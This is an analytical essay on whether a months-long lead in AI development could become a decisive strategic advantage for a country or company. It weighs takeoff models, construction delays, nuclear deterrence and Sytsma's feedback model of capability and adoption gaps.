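The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, connects this idea with a hard takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes vastly more intelligent than people. If that happened, a follower might never get the chance to catch up.

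Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked when a small lead would turn into such an advantage. He began by asking why the most advanced economy doesn't pull further and further ahead, given that knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders, so a poorer country can grow quickly by importing what others have worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species.

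He then described two extremes. In a local takeoff, a few secretive projects build AI systems so different from one another that an improvement to one is useless to the rest. The leader finds a basic advance that the others lack, and its seven-day lead grows into a technological advantage that lets it shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. In a global takeoff, many similar AI systems trade improvements, and each developer earns more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. Followers can catch up cheaply, so no developer gets far ahead.

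In the two-developer model, the size of the lead depends heavily on how fast software improves. In the central case, with the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, a seven-day lead never exceeds about a tenth of an order, which makes the leader's software about 25% more efficient. If r starts at 2.4, the same seven days give a lead of more than 3 orders at the peak. Yudkowsky expected the local outcome mainly because he expected returns to be very high. He imagined a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival would find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. He conceded that sharing code had sped up progress in chess programs, and this moved him towards thinking the global outcome was possible.

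Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he reasons, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He later corrected the rest of the argument but still stood by this step.

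A four-month lead is only just inside that range. It would be enough if technology in general were advancing 100 times as fast, but at 10 times it would equal little more than three years of progress at the normal pace. His comparison also concerns ships, aircraft and the industry behind them. A software-only loop improves AI systems, and the leader would still have to turn those improvements into things it could use against a rival.

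### The case that it is not

Turning better AI into power takes time, and more intelligence would not shorten much of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "asymmetric acceleration" in which AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and anything researchers can simulate, do less for fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and hardly speed up people at all. They suggest that a tenfold speed-up in technology would be like technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A one-month delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead. In the United States, a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

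Construction is slower still. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring a chip factory into operation and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. In the central case, a gap of more than one order of magnitude lasts 6.5 to 13.5 months, so it would usually close before the leader finished a building started at the beginning of the loop. Better AI could speed up construction, but it would have to do so severalfold for the building to be ready in time.

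A leader that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would also have to prevent retaliation. Luisa Rodriguez's interview guests doubt that AI could make anyone confident of doing this, because nobody can test a first strike, or an attack on a rival's command networks, against the real target. AI also can't reach bunkers 700 metres underground. The guests think the most plausible approach is a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. Even a first strike that was 95% effective would be a gamble, because it would leave 15 of 300 warheads.

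Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate among experts over whether human-level AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spread destructive capabilities, a follower several orders of magnitude behind could still do enough damage to deter the leader.

Rivals would also respond to a visible lead, perhaps by pooling their research or refusing to trade with the leader. Kokotajlo thinks a research coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people who work closely together. A coalition may be easier to organise once AI systems do the research, since two companies could combine their chips and run the better model on all of them. By the growth law, two equal followers that did this would speed up by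 23% to 52%.

### After software stalls

A leader close to the limit would have many very capable AI researchers and little left for them to do in software. It could move them to chip design, robotics or weapons while the follower's researchers were still working on software, so the follower would be behind in the next field too. If progress there also accelerated, a new gap would open as the software gap closed. This could happen in chips, which have room to improve by several orders of magnitude.

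*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, describes where this could lead. Robots would automate physical work, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade the leading countries' economies would dwarf the others. Those countries could then win a war by outproducing their rivals, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner thinks this would not require "godlike advances", but he admits that many frictions could slow it down.

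A follower that starts the same growth a few months later would not fall far behind. Suppose two economies are the same size, and the leader's growth jumps from 3% to 30% a year. If the follower's growth stays at 3%, the leader's economy is ten times as large after a decade. If the follower's growth also jumps to 30% four months later, the leader's economy stays 8% larger. A short head start becomes decisive in this way only if something stops the follower's growth from speeding up too.

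Sytsma studied what that something could be. His model follows two gaps between a leading and a following group of countries, one in the quality of their AI (x) and one in how widely they use it (z), both measured on a logarithmic scale. After the initial head start is over, and if chips are plentiful,

dx/dt = −a × x + β × z

dz/dt = −b × z + ρ × x

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps close as ideas spread and followers catch up. β measures how much the technology improves as its use grows, for example because use supplies data, and ρ measures how much use grows as the technology improves. Both gaps shrink to zero if a × b is larger than β × ρ, and grow without limit if it is smaller.

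Sytsma gave the leader the same six-month head start in several examples. The closest to a software ceiling is one he calls a scaling wall, in which a and b are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the feedbacks, βρ, is 0.005, far below ab at 0.0625, and the two sides soon return to parity. In another example, the technology gap still closes by itself at a similar rate, 0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. There βρ is 0.81 and ab is 0.04, and the leader pulls away even though its AI never improves itself.

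The leader can also spend the extra income on chips, which let it use more AI and give it more compute for research. This could turn a temporary software lead into a lasting hardware lead. In his simulations, a shortage of chips sometimes protects the leader because the follower earns too little to buy the chips it needs to catch up.

None of this gives a probability that a lead would last. Sytsma had no data from which to estimate β and ρ, so he drew them from the whole range between 0 and 1. He also assumed that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably. But based on the model, it would be useful to measure how quickly customers' use of an AI system makes the system better. If this happens quickly, a lead of a few months could last well after the software gap has closed. Second Thoughts describes a milder version of this effect at OpenAI and Anthropic,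 where success attracts the money, customers and staff that produce more success.

A leader could also hold its rivals back directly. Kokotajlo notes that large companies with a technological lead often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter the market. A government could restrict a rival's access to chips, which would slow both the rival's software research and its use of AI.

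Sytsma's simulations suggest that a follower gets much more from responding while the gap is small. Once the gap is wide, the follower can still delay or avoid dominance based on income and data, but it can do little about dominance based on AI improving itself. It would have to act quickly in either case. In the two-developer model with a four-month lag, the software gap peaks between four and eight months after the leader starts its loop, and the leader may not announce that it has started.
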